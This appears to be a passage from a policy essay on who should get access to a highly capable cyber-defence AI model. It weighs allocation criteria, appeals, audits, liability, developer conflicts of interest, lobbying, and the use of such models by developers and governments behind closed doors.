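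A body allocating access would first need public criteria. It could consider how many people depend on an applicant's software, whether the applicant can repair what it finds, how well it protects its accounts, and whether it could get similar help elsewhere. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests that governments provide standard tests of what models can do, which would give everyone the same information to start from.

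Applicants would also need a way to appeal, with written reasons, a deadline and a different reviewer. A security firm could lose customers while it waits, so the body might give the firm a lower level of access until it decides the appeal.

Outside auditors should check both how people use the model and how the body makes its decisions. The records they check would include details of unfixed flaws, which would make the auditors a target for attackers. They could reduce this danger by inspecting a sample on the developer's premises instead of copying everything. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so the body would have to reserve some access for people who don't use the model for defence.

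Liability may be the hardest part to get right. Suppose approving a testing firm creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse that would cost $50 million, an expected cost of $50,000, while refusing it leaves flaws in its clients' systems with an expected cost of $200,000. Approval is better overall, but if the approving body has to pay only when someone it approved misuses the model, it will save money by refusing. The law could avoid this by holding the user responsible for misuse and judging the body on whether it followed its own criteria, both when it approves and when it refuses.

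Singh's suggestion wouldn't need a new institution, because companies can already ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration under competition law. The department's answer to the Glasswing partners could limit what they share and how long they keep the model to themselves. It gave such answers quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. This approach would protect the security firm more than the volunteer or the hospital, because competition law isn't designed to identify who most needs protection from attacks.

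### Lobbying and the developer's own interests

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that, by June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Nolan reports that the Bank of England had pressed for British banks to get access, and that concern about the model dominated the April meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos urged US officials to reverse the June export controls.

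R Street says that tiered access "picks winners and losers". The charge is plausible because AI developers now control a tool that security companies badly want. Singh and R Street explain how excluded firms could lose business, but they do not show that any have.

The developers also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own code-scanning products, so a firm applying for access might be competing with the company that reviews its application. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners, and they also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds. Their selection doesn't prove favouritism, because all three make software that much of the world depends on, and a neutral body would probably have chosen them too. JPMorganChase's selection is harder to explain this way, because it isn't mainly a software maker and, although it is an important bank, other banks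 had to ask for access.

Restricting access to a model can also be good marketing. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, notes that describing a model as powerful and too risky to release guarantees attention from investors and security teams. Singh recalls that OpenAI once withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but its later release didn't lead to the large-scale harms OpenAI had feared. Mythos Preview differs because government testers in Britain and the United States confirmed that it was unusually capable. Anthropic may have benefited from the publicity and still been right about the danger. It also gave up sales by withholding the model.

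Open access can serve a company's sales just as well. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps to predict its view of open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when more people run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and didn't join the dozens of companies that signed a July letter supporting open weights. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, but they signed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* suggests that OpenAI's broader programme also gave it a position that the Trump administration could prefer to Anthropic's.

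Every major participant has something to sell, so none of them is a good sole judge of who should have access. People outside governments and large companies also have a stake. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* criticises Anthropic for bringing in no labour unions or civil society groups. These groups might have little to add on how to patch a kernel, but they could reasonably help decide who gets access first, such as whether hospitals should come before banks.

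### Use behind closed doors

Rules for customers do not restrict how the developer uses its own model. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far, because even perfect checks on customers would not have prevented it.

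A developer that searches for flaws also builds a list of them. By November, Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidate flaws it had found. Someone who stole the list, or an employee who misused it, could attack real systems without the model.

Government access raises a similar problem. Nolan reports that in April the White House was preparing to let departments including Defense, Justice and Homeland Security use a version of Mythos. Some of that use would be defensive, but the NSA could also use such a model for attacks, and keeping it from the public leaves intelligence agencies with fewer rivals. The Stimson Center therefore worries that restrictions will concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

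Supporters of restriction can reply that governments with their own experts gain less from the model than a criminal would. The model may add little to those experts' skill, but it still lets the same team search far more software.

None of the first three access rules directly addresses how developers and spy agencies use their own unpublished models. Open weights would let outsiders study a published model, but would not reveal this internal use. A public body could do better if the law let it inspect internal use. It would need to be independent of both the intelligence agencies and the companies, or it might vet volunteers who seek access while ignoring the government's own use. It could, for example, require agencies to report the flaws they find to software makers, with any exceptions approved by an outside reviewer.

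### What should change someone's mind?

People who want to keep access to a small group should become more willing to widen it if newly verified users fix many serious flaws and rarely misuse the model. Developers could publish figures on both. If a developer found no misuse among 1,500 users, the true rate would probably be below 0.2%, which is the break-even rate in the first example above. (The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of users.) This result would be convincing only if the developer's monitoring could catch most misuse. Several serious attacks by verified users would be a good reason to go back to a smaller group.

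The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November is a test of the case for openness. If criminals mostly keep using old flaws over the following year and the number of zero-day attacks barely changes, opponents of open weights should conclude that releasing a model at this level adds less risk than they feared. If investigators instead trace a wave of new attacks to the model, supporters should accept that the delay was worth more than they thought. The evidence may be hard to interpret, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used and other models will improve in the meantime.

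To help judge whether a developer should decide who gets access, an auditor could compare its approval rates for similar applicants. If it approved 90% of security firms that were already large customers but only 60% of equally qualified firms that weren't, leaving the decision with it would be hard to defend. If the rates were about the same, and a public body took months over each application or favoured firms with political connections, the developer would look like the better choice.

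That comparison might not persuade someone who thinks people should have a say in decisions that put them at risk. They could still want a public body even if the developer had chosen well, and they would care more about whether that body actually gave people like the hospital's patients any influence.
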